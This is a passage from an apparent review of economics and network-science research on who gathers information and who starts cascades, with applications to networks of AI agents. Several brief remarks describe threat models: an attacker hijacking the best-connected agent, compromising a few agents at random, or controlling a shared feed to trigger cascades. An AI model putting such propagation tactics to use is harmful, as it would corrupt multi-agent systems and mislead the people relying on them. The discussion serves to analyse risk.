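Neither model covers strongly complementary information, where the pieces are worth more together than the sum of their separate values. The following example, which is not from either paper, shows how different the outcome can be.

Ten agents belong to a connected network that their developer has already built and paid for. Each works on a part of a problem that no other agent can access. The value to everyone depends on the smallest amount any agent has gathered, as when a proof is only as good as its weakest step. The function f and the cost c are as before, so agent i's payoff is f(m) − c·xᵢ, where m is the smallest of the ten amounts.

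An agent gains nothing by gathering more than the least productive of the others does. If it gathers less than that, and less than one unit, it would do better to gather more, because its own amount limits everyone. In equilibrium, all ten agents must therefore gather the same amount, so either all of them produce or none do. Any common amount from zero to one unit is an equilibrium.

No agent gains by leaving either outcome on its own. If nobody else is gathering, an agent that starts bears a cost and gets nothing of value. If all ten gather one unit each, each has a net payoff of 0.19 and would lose it by stopping. A slightly lower cost no longer makes one agent the only producer, because that agent cannot make up for what the others don't gather. A higher cost matters more, because an agent with a cost of 0.52 would stop at 0.92 units, and nobody else would then gather more than that.

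Agents also have no reason to leave the work to others in this example, because one unit each is both an equilibrium and the best outcome for the group. In the network model with ordinary information, by contrast, a hub gathers one unit when 19 would be best for a group of ten agents. But under the smallest-contribution rule, the agents may never start gathering information.

All of this depends on each agent having sole access to its part. Suppose a key has two halves and any agent can fetch either. One agent could then fetch both, and the others could link to it. So even strongly complementary information can have a single producer if one agent can collect all the pieces.

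### When signals are complements

It is hard to say in general which information behaves this way. In *When are signals complements or substitutes?*, Börgers, Hernando-Veciana and Krähmer (2013) call two signals complements only if, in every decision problem, each becomes more valuable when the other is available. The mask and the masked secret described earlier meet this standard for any decision about the secret, because each is worthless without the other. The two halves of an eight-digit key are complements for opening a lock, but they fail the standard because an agent paid for getting at least one half right gains nothing from learning the second half.

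Whether two pieces of information are complements or substitutes can also depend on what an agent already believes. According to *All Substitution Is Local* (2026), it depends on where the agent's beliefs lie relative to a decision boundary, the point at which a different action becomes best. Suppose an AI agent should install a software patch only if it is at least 90% sure that the patch is safe. It can run two independent tests, each of which passes 80% of safe patches and 20% of unsafe ones. If the agent starts out 50% sure, the tests are complements, because one pass raises its confidence only to 80%, which does not change its decision, while two raise it to 94%. If it starts out 85% sure, they are substitutes, because a single pass raises its confidence to 96% and the second test adds much less than the first. A hub that forwards only the most useful results would therefore need to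 know what each recipient already believes.

Complementary sources can go unused for a long time. Liang and Mu (2020), in *Complementary Information and Learning Traps*, study agents that act one after another. Each consults one source, makes the result public and cares only about reducing the current uncertainty about one unknown quantity. One of their examples has three sources, all equally noisy:

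- a plain source that measures the quantity directly;
- a sensitive source that responds three times as strongly to the quantity, but has an unknown bias;
- a calibration source that measures only the bias.

The agents would gain precision 2.25 times as fast by alternating between the sensitive and calibration sources as by using the plain source. But if the bias is uncertain enough (a variance above 8 when the noise variance is 1), the first agent's best choice is the plain source. The next agent learns nothing about the bias from the result, so it and every later agent make the same choice. Liang and Mu call this a learning trap. *All Substitution Is Local* explains it with the same geometry as the patch example, in which a source has little value until its results could change a decision.

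The paper's main theorem identifies when traps can arise. A complementary set is a set of sources that would eventually reveal the quantity if agents kept consulting them all, but not if any one were missing. If the smallest such set has as many sources as there are unknowns, counting the biases, the agents eventually find the fastest sources. If it has fewer, they can get stuck on slower ones. In the example, there are two unknowns, the quantity and the bias, but the plain source is a complementary set by itself, so agents can get stuck.

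Even trapped agents eventually learn a fixed quantity, and the average loss per period shrinks towards zero for a patient society. The average loss can remain large if the quantity drifts. Liang and Mu find that supplying information about the bias, or rewarding agents for information acquired over many periods, can free them from the trap.

Everyone in this model sees every result, so there are no hubs. The choice of sources still becomes concentrated, because agents keep returning to the ones that are useful on their own. AI agents that write to a shared log could have the same problem if their developer scored each of them on its immediate contribution. No agent would then have a reason to spend its turn calibrating a tool for later agents.

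When agents hold different pieces of information, one agent's research can also encourage others to do more of their own. *Information Diversity and Complementarities in Trading and Information Acquisition* (Goldstein and Yang, 2015) models traders who know different facts that affect the value of the same security. Heavy trading on one fact reduces the uncertainty of trading on the other, which makes it more profitable to gather information about the other. In the network model, by contrast, one agent's research replaces another's.

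### When agents want to match one another

The results so far concern complementary information. If agents instead have complementary actions, meaning that each gains by doing what the others do, influence can become concentrated even when no agent knows more than any other. Herskovic and Ramos (2020), in *Acquiring Information through Peers*, study identical agents that form links to acquire information and care about one another's actions. The equilibrium network is hierarchical. If each additional link costs at least as much as the one before, the network also has a core-periphery structure, and the identical agents end up with different payoffs.

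As the Herskovic and Ramos appendix sets out, each agent has its own signal about the state of the world and can pay to observe the signals of others. Its ideal action is

(1 − r)·θ + r·ā,

where θ is the true state, ā is the average action of the other agents and r is the weight on matching them. The agent loses the square of the distance between its action and this ideal.

All the signals are equally accurate about θ, but one that many agents observe is also a good predictor of what those agents will do. In an earlier version of the paper, Herskovic and Ramos call an agent whose signal is widely observed an "opinion maker". In a strict equilibrium, an agent that observes another agent's signal also observes every signal that is more influential. A signal becomes influential when many agents observe it, and that influence gives other agents a reason to observe it too. As r approaches one,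 the average action comes to depend only on the signals that everyone observes and the beliefs that all agents held at the start, however accurate the other signals are.

Galeotti and Goyal's producers attract links because they have gathered information that others would otherwise have to gather themselves. The hubs in this model, the opinion makers, attract links even though their signals are no better than anyone else's. For instance, if ten programming agents need to agree on a file format, they could each follow agent 4 only because the others read its messages.

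Even when agents have local knowledge, an agent's influence can depend more on how much the others need to coordinate with it than on the importance of what it knows. In *Communication and Influence* (2011), Calvó-Armengol, de Martí and Prat model agents that each know something about their own circumstances and can invest in speaking and listening to one another. Each agent needs to coordinate with some agents more than with others. When coordination matters far more than adapting to local circumstances, an agent's influence on all the others is roughly proportional to a standard measure of its centrality, the Invariant Method index.

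When everyone tries to match a core, additional information can also make agents worse off. *Network Heterogeneity and Value of Information* (Murayama, 2025) analyses agents that want their actions to fit the facts and stay close to their neighbours' actions. Public information makes these agents better off when their interactions are uniform, but can make them worse off in a core-periphery network. This happens because core agents react too strongly to a noisy public signal, and their neighbours on the periphery have to follow the resulting swings to stay aligned with them.

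## Simulations of whether influential agents start large cascades

The models so far describe where agents settle once none of them wants to change its choice, not how a choice spreads from one agent to the next. They therefore cannot show whether well-connected agents are better at starting a cascade. Watts and Dodds studied this version of the law by simulation. They created networks of 10,000 individuals, made one individual in each adopt a new option and counted how many others followed. They compared cascades started by an average individual with those started by an "influential", someone in the top 10% by the number of others they influence. The 10% cut-off is arbitrary, but they reached the same conclusions with other cut-offs.

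### The critical mass and the cascade window

In the basic model, links are random and run both ways, and most individuals have close to the average number of contacts. Everyone follows a threshold rule, adopting the new option once a set fraction of their contacts has done so. In *A simple model of global cascades on random networks*, Watts (2002) had already worked out when this rule produces large cascades.

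Suppose the threshold is 0.18. Someone with five contacts adopts after one of them has, because one fifth is more than 0.18, but someone with six needs two adopters, because one sixth is less. When a cascade begins with a single individual in a large random network, hardly anyone has two adopting contacts at first, so the option can spread only through people with five contacts or fewer, whom Watts and Dodds call early adopters. Early adopters are a critical mass if enough of them are linked to form a cluster that extends across the network. Once that cluster has adopted, the rest of the network usually follows, because people with many contacts now have several who have adopted.

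Watts's condition for a large cascade can be written as

Σ (k·pₖ/z) · vₖ · (k − 1) > 1,

where pₖ is the share of individuals with k contacts, z is the average number of contacts and vₖ is the share of those with k contacts who would adopt after just one contact had. The first factor is the chance that a random link leads to someone with k contacts. The last is the number of other people to whom that person can pass the option. The sum is therefore the average number of onward links that each link opens up, and the cascade keeps growing if it exceeds one.

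With a threshold of 0.18, the condition holds when individuals have between about 1.0 and 5.8 contacts on average, a range called the cascade window. Below this range, the network is too fragmented for adoption to spread far. Above it, too many individuals need at least two of their contacts to adopt before they do. At the upper edge, nearly half the population would still adopt after one contact did, but these individuals have the fewest contacts, so they do not form a large enough connected cluster.

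Large cascades are rare just inside the upper edge, but they reach almost everyone. Watts ran 1,000 trials there on networks of 1,000 individuals and saw only one large cascade. The others died out quickly. Similarly, a developer who tests a group of AI agents by corrupting one at a time could see hundreds of harmless failures before one spreads to the whole group.

### How little influentials gain

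When individuals have three contacts on average and the threshold is 0.18, an influential reaches about six others, but the cascades that influentials start are barely larger than those started by average individuals.

A formula from Watts's paper explains why. If S is the share of the population in the main cluster of early adopters, someone with k contacts starts a large cascade with probability

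1 − (1 − S)ᵏ.

In this case, Watts's equations give an S of about 0.79. Someone with three contacts then succeeds about 99% of the time, so someone with six contacts can hardly do better. The size of a large cascade hardly depends on who started it either, because it tends to reach everyone connected to the network.

Contacts matter more near the edges of the window, where S is small. If S is 0.01, someone with three contacts has a 3% chance of starting a large cascade and someone with six has a 6% chance. In the simulations, influentials had a clear advantage near both edges. But the advantage was more than proportional to their contacts only in a narrow range near the upper edge, where someone with twice as many contacts started cascades more than twice as large.

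Watts and Dodds acknowledge that whether influentials must pass this test to count as important depends on how much money or effort it takes to recruit them. A marketer who pays twice as much for someone with twice as many contacts needs at least twice the effect. An attacker who can hijack any one AI agent with the same effort would choose the best-connected agent even for a small advantage. But protecting only that agent would achieve little in the middle of the window, because almost any other agent could start the same cascade.

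Influentials could also matter by spreading a cascade that someone else started. Watts and Dodds measured how influential the early adopters were in cascades that reached more than 1,000 individuals. They were more influential than average when people had an average of 1.5 contacts, and less influential than average when people had 5.75. In both cases, their influence was below the average for the top 10%. Under the threshold rule, people with many contacts are good at spreading an option but slow to adopt it, so a cascade has to spread through the best-connected of the people who are easy to influence.

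### Changing the network and the rule

Watts and Dodds then varied the assumptions most likely to have biased their results against influentials. The table shows the results for influentials in starting cascades and in spreading them early on.

| Rule and network | Where influentials' advantage as starters is more than proportional to their contacts | Are early adopters typically influentials? |
| --- | --- | --- |
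| Threshold rule, similar numbers of contacts | Narrow range near the upper edge of the window | No |
| Threshold rule, very unequal numbers of contacts | Near both edges | No |
| Threshold rule, integrated groups | Narrow range in sparse networks | No |
| Threshold rule, concentrated groups | Nowhere | No |
| Contagion rule, similar numbers of contacts | Nowhere | No |
| Contagion rule, very unequal numbers of contacts | Nowhere | Yes, at first, in sparse networks |

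The second row is the most favourable to the law of the few. Individuals still have three contacts on average, but the most influential one reaches 119 others instead of 12. At the lower edge of the window, influentials start cascades more than ten times the average size, although they have only about six times the average number of contacts.

But cascades in the unequal network are smaller overall. Even those that influentials start are smaller, on average, than those that average individuals start in the more equal network. If a few people have 100 contacts and the average stays at three, many others must have very few. These people are easy to influence but have hardly anyone to pass the option to, so the critical mass is weaker. An idea would therefore spread further, on average, if ordinary influentials in the more equal network started it.

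Random links are also unrealistic, since people's contacts tend to know one another. Watts and Dodds therefore divided the population into groups and linked each group to a few others. In integrated networks, an individual is as likely to know a given member of a neighbouring group as a given member of their own. In concentrated networks, they know at least as many people in their own group as in all neighbouring groups combined. At some densities, influentials in concentrated networks started smaller cascades than average individuals did. Watts and Dodds attribute this to influentials belonging to groups full of other influentials, who are hard to persuade.

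The last variation replaces the threshold with a contagion rule from epidemiology. Each encounter with an adopter has the same chance of converting a person, whatever that person's other contacts are doing, and adopters stop spreading the option after a while. People with many contacts are now easier to influence because they have more chances to be converted. The window no longer has an upper edge, and denser networks produce larger and more frequent cascades.

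Under this rule, influentials are now both persuasive and easy to persuade. Their advantage as starters is still always less than proportional to their number of contacts, even when one of them reaches 119 people. Average individuals start larger cascades than before, and those started by influentials are no smaller. The best-connected individuals matter more as carriers under this rule. In sparse, unequal networks, they dominate the first two rounds of adoption after the start.

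### What Watts and Dodds concluded

Watts and Dodds conclude that influentials are neither necessary nor sufficient for large cascades. Under most of the conditions they simulated, cascades depended on a critical mass of easily influenced people influencing one another. They compare a large cascade to a forest fire, whose size nobody would attribute to the spark. Dodds said in Science News' *The Power of Being Influenced* that the same match would have had no effect in the rain.

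They also warn against explaining a large cascade by looking back at who started it. Every large cascade has a first adopter, and it is easy to find something special about that person afterwards. In the simulations, that person often just happened to be next to the critical mass.

These claims are about models, and Watts and Dodds leave the question of whether influentials matter in practice to empirical work. They mainly demand that anyone who claims influentials matter specify who influences whom, and how. Like Katz and Lazarsfeld, they consider only personal influence, so they also exclude bloggers with large followings, whom they see as closer to newspaper columnists than to friends.

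### When one contact is never enough

Every cascade under the threshold rule begins with people who need only one adopting contact. Centola and Macy (2007), in *Complex Contagions and the Weakness of Long Ties*, studied what happens when everyone needs more than one. They call a behaviour a complex contagion if people adopt it only after contact with at least two different adopters, as is often the case with risky or unfamiliar practices. News and diseases are usually simple contagions, for which one source is enough.

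The difference is easiest to see on a ring where everyone is linked to the two nearest people on each side. If two neighbours adopt, the next person along is linked to both and adopts too, and the behaviour travels round the ring. A single link across the ring would give a simple contagion a shortcut but wouldn't help a complex one, because the person at the far end would hear from only one adopter. If that link replaced a local one, it could stop the behaviour from spreading. The behaviour would need three links between the same two neighbourhoods to cross the ring. Centola and Macy call this a wide bridge.

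They found the same pattern on a grid of 40,000 people with eight neighbours each. Replacing local links with random ones made simple contagions spread faster. When people needed two adopting neighbours, a moderate number of random links helped, but the behaviour stopped spreading once about 10% of all links were random. When people needed three, it stopped at about 3%.

Centola and Macy also simulated a network in which most individuals had fewer than five contacts and a few hubs had more than 100. Everyone, including the hubs, needed two adopters among their contacts before adopting. Even with these hubs, replacing 0.1% of the links with random ones blocked almost every cascade. The hubs were not hard to persuade, but each hub could supply only one of the two adopters that each of its contacts needed.

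Centola and Macy allow one exception, for hubs that can make others adopt a behaviour without support from anyone else. They tested this by giving 5,000 of the 40,000 individuals this power, and found that complex contagions still needed wide bridges. However, they kept average influence constant by making everyone else less persuasive, so the behaviour spread less easily from the people whom the powerful individuals had converted. That assumption is questionable for AI agents, because instructing workers to obey a coordinator need not make them less persuasive to one another.

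In a reply to Centola and Macy, *Long ties accelerate noisy threshold-based contagions* (Eckles, Mossel and colleagues, 2018) challenges the strictness of the threshold by letting individuals who normally need two adopters occasionally adopt after one. In simulations with 1,000 individuals, a network with many random links spread the behaviour faster than a purely local one once the chance of such an adoption exceeded about 0.7% per round. Eckles, Mossel and colleagues also proved that the required chance falls as the network grows.

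Centola and Macy had also tried thresholds with an element of chance, and random links still slowed the spread. But their adopters could drop the behaviour again, especially when few of their contacts supported it. In the model of Eckles and colleagues, adoption is permanent, so the behaviour can keep spreading from each chance adoption. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so an AI agent will sometimes act on a single message that it would normally ignore. The change may last if the agent saves a new procedure to its memory, but an agent revising its answer in a debate can change back in the next round.

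Recent simulations of firms also suggest that cascades depend on more than the starter's position. In *When a Few Misfits Trigger Digital Adoption Cascades* (2026), firms switch to digital methods after seeing others do well with them. Cascades occurred only when firms could observe enough others, switching brought a sizeable benefit, and there were either enough well-placed starters or pioneers with low thresholds. Firms that could observe 50 others could typically see about 25 successful adopters by the time they switched.

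### Which assumptions suit AI agents

Watts and Dodds doubted that anyone in practice has as much influence as the best-connected individual in their unequal network, and they knew of no study showing that one person had directly influenced more than 100 others. But an AI agent on a shared platform can write to thousands. Watts and Dodds also assumed that a person's influence over each contact stays equally strong no matter how many contacts that person has, an assumption they thought favored influentials. It fits AI agents better than people, since an agent can send a thousand identical messages without giving any recipient less attention. The unequal network is therefore the better starting point for open platforms. Even in that network, hubs matter most as starters when large cascades are only just possible.

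The assumption of two-way links fits AI agents less well. Under the threshold rule, two-way links make people with many contacts hard to influence, because everyone they reach also influences them. But an AI agent can read very little and still have a large audience. For example, one agent might read a single news feed and write a digest for 5,000 others. If all of them had a threshold of 0.18, the writer would repeat whatever the feed reported, and any reader with five sources or fewer would adopt the claim immediately. Such an agent is both easily influenced and influential, a combination that is rare in the basic model.

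*Impact of directionality and correlation on contagion* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2018) analysed the threshold rule in networks with one-way links. Large cascades were possible under a wider range of conditions when individuals who listened to few others tended to reach many. The range was narrower when those who reached many also listened to many, except in some very sparse networks. For the same total number of links, one-way networks were also more prone to large cascades than two-way ones. Xu and colleagues did not compare influential starters with average ones, so their results do not show how much of the danger comes from a few agents.

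A coordinator is different because it reads reports from the same agents it instructs. If it followed a threshold rule of 0.18 and had 100 workers, 18 of them would have to adopt a mistaken belief before it did. But if the workers must follow its instructions, a mistake by the coordinator reaches all of them in one step. The coordinator is then Centola and Macy's exception, a hub that needs no support from others. It is also much closer to a broadcaster than to a well-connected friend, so the finding that influentials matter only modestly should not reassure anyone about coordinators.

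Rossman and Fisher (2021), in *Network hubs cease to be influential in the presence of low levels of advertising*, added a broadcaster to a network of contacts. In each round, an individual who has not yet adopted does so with probability

α + β × (the fraction of their contacts who have adopted),

where α is the strength of advertising or other outside influence and β is the strength of personal influence. Without any advertising, a cascade in a network of 1,000 individuals reached half of them more than twice as fast if it began with the most central individual instead of a random one. In networks built from real emails, the advantage was about tenfold.

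Even very weak advertising removed most of this advantage. Rossman and Fisher expressed advertising strength as a percentage of the level at which advertising alone would reach the whole network within 100 rounds in half of all trials. At 0.26% of that level, the central individual's advantage had already dropped steeply, and above about 3% it had almost vanished. Advertising in effect adds starters across the network, so the position of the first one soon stops mattering. Rossman and Fisher measured how fast an option spreads, whereas Watts and Dodds measured how far it spreads.

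AI agents often share a source that could act like advertising, such as a search tool, a news feed or a common set of instructions. If so, it may matter little which agent picks up an idea first. Influence would still be concentrated, but in the shared source, and whoever controlled it could start the same cascade in many places at once.

Agents built on the same model may also start cascades together, without any broadcaster, if they respond to a situation in the same way. Watts and Dodds always began with one individual, but according to *Contagion on complex networks with persuasion*, enough starters produce large cascades whatever the threshold. However, Watts found that cascades were possible over a wider range of conditions when individuals had different thresholds. Ten copies of one model with the same instructions probably have more similar thresholds than ten people do, so a group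 that mixes several models could be more prone to cascades that begin with a single agent.

The largest uncertainty is what rule AI agents follow when they respond to one another. *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents* (Baumann and Starnini, 2026) found that the agents it tested did not respond to a fixed fraction or a fixed number of their contacts. To learn whether a few agents could start a large cascade, a developer should therefore measure how often agents act on a single message, and how well the agents that do so are linked to one another, before counting each agent's contacts.

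## What studies of people have found

Watts and Dodds left the question of whether influential people matter in practice to empirical studies. Researchers have since studied who gathers information in laboratory groups, whose posts spread on Twitter, how emailed messages reach strangers, and whether health campaigns work better when they start with popular villagers. The laboratory results support the law of the few the most, partly because they concern who gathers information and who attracts links, not who starts cascades.

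### Hubs in the laboratory

In *Network Formation in Large Groups*, Choi, Goyal and Moisan (2019) had 1,096 people in Spain play a version of Galeotti and Goyal's model for money. Each person could buy up to 20 units of information at 11 points each and form links at 95 points each. A link gave both people all the units the other had bought, and half of the units bought by the other's neighbours. Groups had 4, 8, 50 or 100 members. In each six-minute round, people could change their purchases and links whenever they liked while watching what the others bought. Their earnings depended on the state of the game at one randomly chosen second.

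At these prices, the theory allows two outcomes. One person, the hub, can buy nine units while everyone else buys nothing and links to the hub. In large groups, 18 of the others can instead buy one unit each while the hub buys nothing and only relays their units. This second outcome is only a near-equilibrium because people must buy whole units. The hub earns 81 points in the first outcome, slightly less than the others' 85, but about 200 in the second, because it gets everyone's units for free.

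The table shows the results when people could see only their own earnings. It gives inequality as the Gini coefficient, which is zero when everyone has the same amount and approaches one when one person has everything.

| Group size | Gini coefficient for links received | Gini coefficient for units bought | Highest possible coefficient | Members who were never the most connected in a round |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
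| 4 | 0.61 | 0.48 | 0.75 | 6% |
| 8 | 0.70 | 0.58 | 0.88 | 31% |
| 50 | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.98 | 93% |
| 100 | 0.89 | 0.75 | 0.99 | 97% |

Choi and colleagues conclude that people follow the law of the few, and follow it more closely in larger groups. Part of the increase in the coefficient is arithmetic, since a group of four cannot have a coefficient above 0.75 even if one person receives every link. But the coefficient for links also rises as a share of the maximum possible for the group's size, from about 80% in the small groups to about 90% in the largest. In each round, only about three people ever held the top position, whether the group had 50 members or 100.

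The evidence that a few people did most of the buying is weaker. A coefficient of 0.75 would result if a quarter of the group bought equal amounts and the rest bought nothing. In the large groups, the most connected person bought 15 units on average, the second most connected bought 13, and everyone else bought about 3. At those rates, the other 48 members of a group of 50 would together buy more than five times as much as the top two, so the hubs did not supply most of the information, even though each bought far more than the other members did.

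They also bought far more than the nine units in the model. In one round with 100 people, a participant attracted most of the links by buying the maximum of 20 units, then cut back and lost the links to a rival who had stayed at 20. In large groups, this competition left the most connected person with median earnings of 59 points, compared with 126.5 for people outside the top two.

Choi and colleagues suspected that these people did not realize how much the top position was costing them. In another version of the experiment, a coloured border around each participant showed everyone that person's earnings. In large groups, the most connected person then bought 61% less and earned about three times as much. Rivals no longer tried to outbid an established hub, and in some groups the hub ended up buying nothing. Links remained almost as concentrated as before. The borders made little difference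 in groups of four and eight.

So changing what people could see turned some hubs from producers into connectors, while the network kept much the same shape. A later version of the paper, *Connectors and influencers* (Choi, Moisan and Goyal, 2022), reports that connector hubs became common in large groups once everyone's earnings were visible. The 2026 revision describes star-like networks throughout, in groups of 8 and of 50.

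These findings rest on few independent groups, since each version of the 2019 experiment had four groups of 50 and three of 100. Earlier experiments, mostly with four to eight people choosing simultaneously, had given mixed results, and in one of them the predicted hub did not emerge. People may need time and a view of the network to settle on a hub. In *Experimental Evidence on Group Size Effects in Network Formation Games*, Choi, Goyal and colleagues (2024) found that a simple rule accounts for their subjects' behaviour: people make the choice with the highest payoff at that moment, but direct their links to whoever is most connected. Under such a rule, a hub can attract links partly because it already has them.

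### Finding a stranger by email

A hub could also matter as a relay. In 2003 Peter Dodds, Roby Muhamad and Duncan Watts published an experiment in which volunteers tried to get a message to one of 18 people in 13 countries. Each participant forwarded it to an acquaintance who seemed closer to the target. According to *On Small-World Networks* (2021), only 384 of 24,163 chains reached their targets. The completed chains averaged about four steps, but longer chains have more chances to break off. After adjusting for this, the typical distance was five to seven steps.

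Participants rarely looked for hubs. *Complexities of social networks* reports that they chose acquaintances mainly for living near the target or having a similar occupation. *How to search a social network* reports that people in successful chains chose a recipient for having many contacts 1.6% of the time, compared with 8.2% in chains that failed.

The experiment suggests that knowing where to send a message is more useful than sending it to whoever has the most contacts. It does not prove that the effect of hubs is negligible, as *On Small-World Networks* claims. The percentages describe why people chose a recipient, and someone chosen for living in the right city may also know many people.

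*How to search a social network* explains that passing a message to one's best-connected contact works well when people differ extremely in how many contacts they have, but the strategy proved unsuitable in simulations on the email network of HP Labs, a research laboratory. An AI agent looking for another agent that can open a certain database faces a similar task. A short description of what each agent can do would probably help it more than a count of each agent's links.

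### Predicting cascades on Twitter

Twitter offered a more direct test of who starts cascades, because researchers could see who followed whom and count the posts that failed to spread as well as those that spread. *Everyone's an Influencer* (Bakshy, Hofman and colleagues, 2011) tracked 74 million postings of web links by 1.6 million users over two months in 2009. If someone posted a link after a person they followed had posted it, the researchers counted this as influence and traced the chain back to its start.

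Most links did not spread, and most of those that did stopped after one step. The average link appeared 1.14 times, counting the original post, but a few appeared thousands of times.

Bakshy and colleagues then used the first month to predict how far each user's links would spread in the second. The only useful predictors were the user's number of followers and how often those followers had reposted the user's links before. Users with more than about 1,870 followers and a strong record of reposts could expect nearly nine further posts per link. The predictions accounted for 98% of the variation when the researchers averaged over users with similar records, but only 34% for individual users. Nearly everyone who started a large cascade had many followers and a strong record of reposts, but most users with both did not start one.

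Paid raters judged the content of 795 links, and the links they found interesting spread further on average. But once the researchers knew who had posted a link, the ratings did not improve their predictions of how far it would spread.

Well-connected users had an advantage as starters, but whether it was worth paying for depended on the price. Bakshy and colleagues imagined a marketer who pays each user one cent per follower, plus a fixed cost for finding and recruiting that user. If recruitment is free, the least influential users, with about 14 followers each, yield more than fifteen times as much influence per dollar as the most influential. If recruitment costs $100 per person, the best choice is still a fairly average user. The most influential users become the best value only when it costs around $1,000.

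Bakshy and colleagues acknowledge that the data are limited because people who follow each other tend to have similar interests, so some of them would have posted the same link anyway. A marketer's message might also spread differently from links that users chose for themselves.

### Choosing whom to tell first

Researchers can avoid this problem by running an experiment in which they choose who starts. Kim and colleagues did this in a trial with 5,773 participants in 32 Honduran villages, published in 2015 as *Social network targeting to maximise population behaviour change*. They promoted multivitamins and chlorine for purifying water, and counted how many villagers redeemed tickets for them. In some villages, the campaign began with the 5% of people whom others had named most often as friends or relatives. In others, it began with random villagers, and in the rest, with friends whom random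 villagers had named.

Starting with the most connected people did no better than starting with people chosen at random for either product. Starting with the named friends increased multivitamin uptake by 12.2% compared with random selection.

Asking people to name their friends is an easy way to find well-connected people, because popular people appear on more lists. Suppose one person in a group of ten has links to the other nine, who have no links to each other. The average member has 1.8 contacts, but a randomly chosen contact of a randomly chosen member has 8.2 on average. This does not explain why the named friends did better than the hubs. Kim and colleagues suggested that the best-connected villagers may know each other, so that a campaign starting with all of them keeps reaching the same people.

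Abhijit Banerjee and his co-authors asked villagers in India who would be good at spreading news. In their field trials, information spread further from these nominees than from randomly chosen villagers. People apparently know something about who passes information on, even if they could not map their village's network.

Akbarpour, Malladi and Saberi (2025), in *Just a Few Seeds More*, question whether carefully selecting the first people to inform is worthwhile. They analysed a standard model in which each newly informed person has one chance to inform each contact. For a broad range of random networks, they proved that either choosing starters at random, with a few extra, reaches more people than the best possible selection, or even the best selection does not spread the information far. In an example from Stanford Graduate School of Business' *Are Influencers Overrated?*, seven random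 starters reach about as many people as five ideal ones.

Suppose, for example, that a piece of news will reach half the population if it starts anywhere in that half, and will otherwise die out. A planner who knows which half that is needs only one starter. A single random starter fails half the time, but seven random starters all fail only once in 128 attempts on average, so choosing them more carefully would improve the odds very little.

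This is consistent with the Indian trials, which tested whether nominees are better than random villagers. Akbarpour and colleagues allow the random group to be larger. Nominees can be better starters and still be a poor use of money if adding two more random people costs less than finding the nominees. Akbarpour and colleagues also assume that a single contact can be enough for someone to adopt a practice. If people adopt only after two of their contacts have, as in Centola and Macy's simulations, seven starters scattered across a large population may persuade nobody.

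Hsiao and Christakis (2026), in *The Influence “Paradox”*, asked whether the value of starting with hubs depends on the network around them. They reexamined the 18 campaigns in the Honduran trial that began with the most connected villagers, nine for chlorine and nine for multivitamins. Chlorine uptake was lower in villages where a few people had a larger share of the links. For multivitamins, the relationship was weak and came mostly from one unusual village. Hsiao and Christakis argue that chlorine is harder to adopt, so villagers need encouragement from more of their contacts. Fewer people did take up chlorine than multivitamins, but with nine villages per product, other differences between the villages could explain the pattern.

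They therefore also simulated networks of 100 people with seven contacts each on average. The ten best-connected people adopted first, and each other person adopted once 15% of their contacts had. Everyone eventually adopted when links were random, but only just over half did when a few people had most of the links. In those concentrated networks, the well-connected people were less likely to be linked to each other. They reached many people at the edges of the network, but those people had few other adopters around them to reinforce the message.

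The dispute is therefore narrower than it looks, but it is not settled. The 2026 results fit Centola's argument that hubs spread news better than they spread practices that need support from several contacts. However, separating the effect of the network from everything else would take trials in hundreds of villages.

### From people to copies of one model

People in these studies differed from one another in ways that ten copies of one language model would not. In the large laboratory groups, a few people competed for the top position while most held back. Copies with the same instructions might all try to become the hub and duplicate the work, or all wait for another agent to start. For them to take on different roles, they would have to differ in some other way, such as the order in which they act or the randomness in their outputs. If the copies also preferred to link to whichever agent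 already had the most links, a head start of a few seconds could decide which agent the others relied on.

The experiment with visible earnings may apply more directly to AI agents, because a developer controls what each agent can see. Showing every agent what the others spend and earn could stop a wasteful contest between hubs, but it could also lead a hub to stop gathering information.

On Twitter, how often a person's past posts were reposted depended partly on how well they chose and presented links. Copies of one model should differ less in this skill, so differences in how often they are reposted would probably depend more on how many readers each has. Individual cascades would still be hard to predict, because chance also affects which posts spread.

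The biggest difference between human networks and networks of AI agents is the cost of mapping them. Akbarpour and colleagues' case against collecting network data is strong partly because finding out who knows whom in a village is expensive. A developer who keeps message logs already knows which AI agents communicate with each other, and can choose starting points carefully at almost no extra cost. An attacker outside the system usually has no map. But if the agents act on a single message, the attacker may not need one, because compromising a few more agents at random could do nearly as much as finding the best ones.

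## Experiments on how information spreads among AI agents

A researcher can ask a language model the same question hundreds of times and get independent answers, which is impossible with a person. Studies of AI agents can therefore measure how an agent responds to its contacts, whereas Watts and Dodds had to assume a threshold rule. In the experiments described here, the researchers fixed the network, so the results concern how agents relay information and start cascades, not which agents would gather it. The results suggest that hubs are easier to sway than the threshold rule implies. A hub that never changes its answer can have the same effect as several ordinary agents, though perhaps only in proportion to its number of links.

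### How many contacts it takes to sway a hub

Baumann and Starnini simulated networks of 1,000 agents running on Mistral 7B, a small open model. They prompted each agent to act as a social media user who tries to maximize engagement. The prompt included a political post and the number of accounts the agent follows that support the post, and the agent answered yes or no to resharing it. An agent saw the post only after a contact had shared it. An agent that declined decided again each time another contact shared the post, while an agent that shared it could not undo that choice.

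The four posts state that migration must be limited, that migration must be stopped, that the police should be defunded, and that everybody should have the right to own a gun. Two of the three networks have random links, with an average of two contacts per agent in one and five in the other. The third has an average of about six contacts per agent. Most of its agents have three to five, but a few hubs have dozens and, in rare cases, more than 100.

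Baumann and Starnini also measured how a single agent responds. They queried the model 200 times for each combination of post, number of contacts and number of sharers, or about two million queries per post. An agent that saw 2 of its 10 contacts share a post almost never shared it. An agent that saw 20 of its 100 contacts share a post shared it with a probability between 0.20 and 0.94, depending on the post. The threshold rule predicts the same behavior for both agents, because the same fraction of their contacts has shared.

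The table shows how many contacts must have shared before an agent has a 50% chance of sharing, and how many would have to if the required fraction were always 0.3.

| Contacts | Fraction needed for even odds | Sharers needed | Sharers needed at a fixed 0.3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 0.28 to 0.34 | 6 to 7 | 6 |
| 50 | 0.18 to 0.29 | 9 to 15 | 15 |
| 152 | 0.08 to 0.12 | 12 to 18 | 46 |

A hub still needs to see more sharers than an agent with few contacts does before it shares, but it also sees more of them. Suppose that 10% of the network has shared a post and the sharers are spread evenly. A hub with 152 contacts sees about 15 sharers, which gives it roughly even odds of sharing, while an agent with four contacts has a 66% chance of seeing none. With the measured response, the hub is therefore likely to be among the first to share, whereas it would be among the last under a fixed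 threshold of 0.3. Hubs were similarly early carriers under Watts and Dodds's contagion rule.

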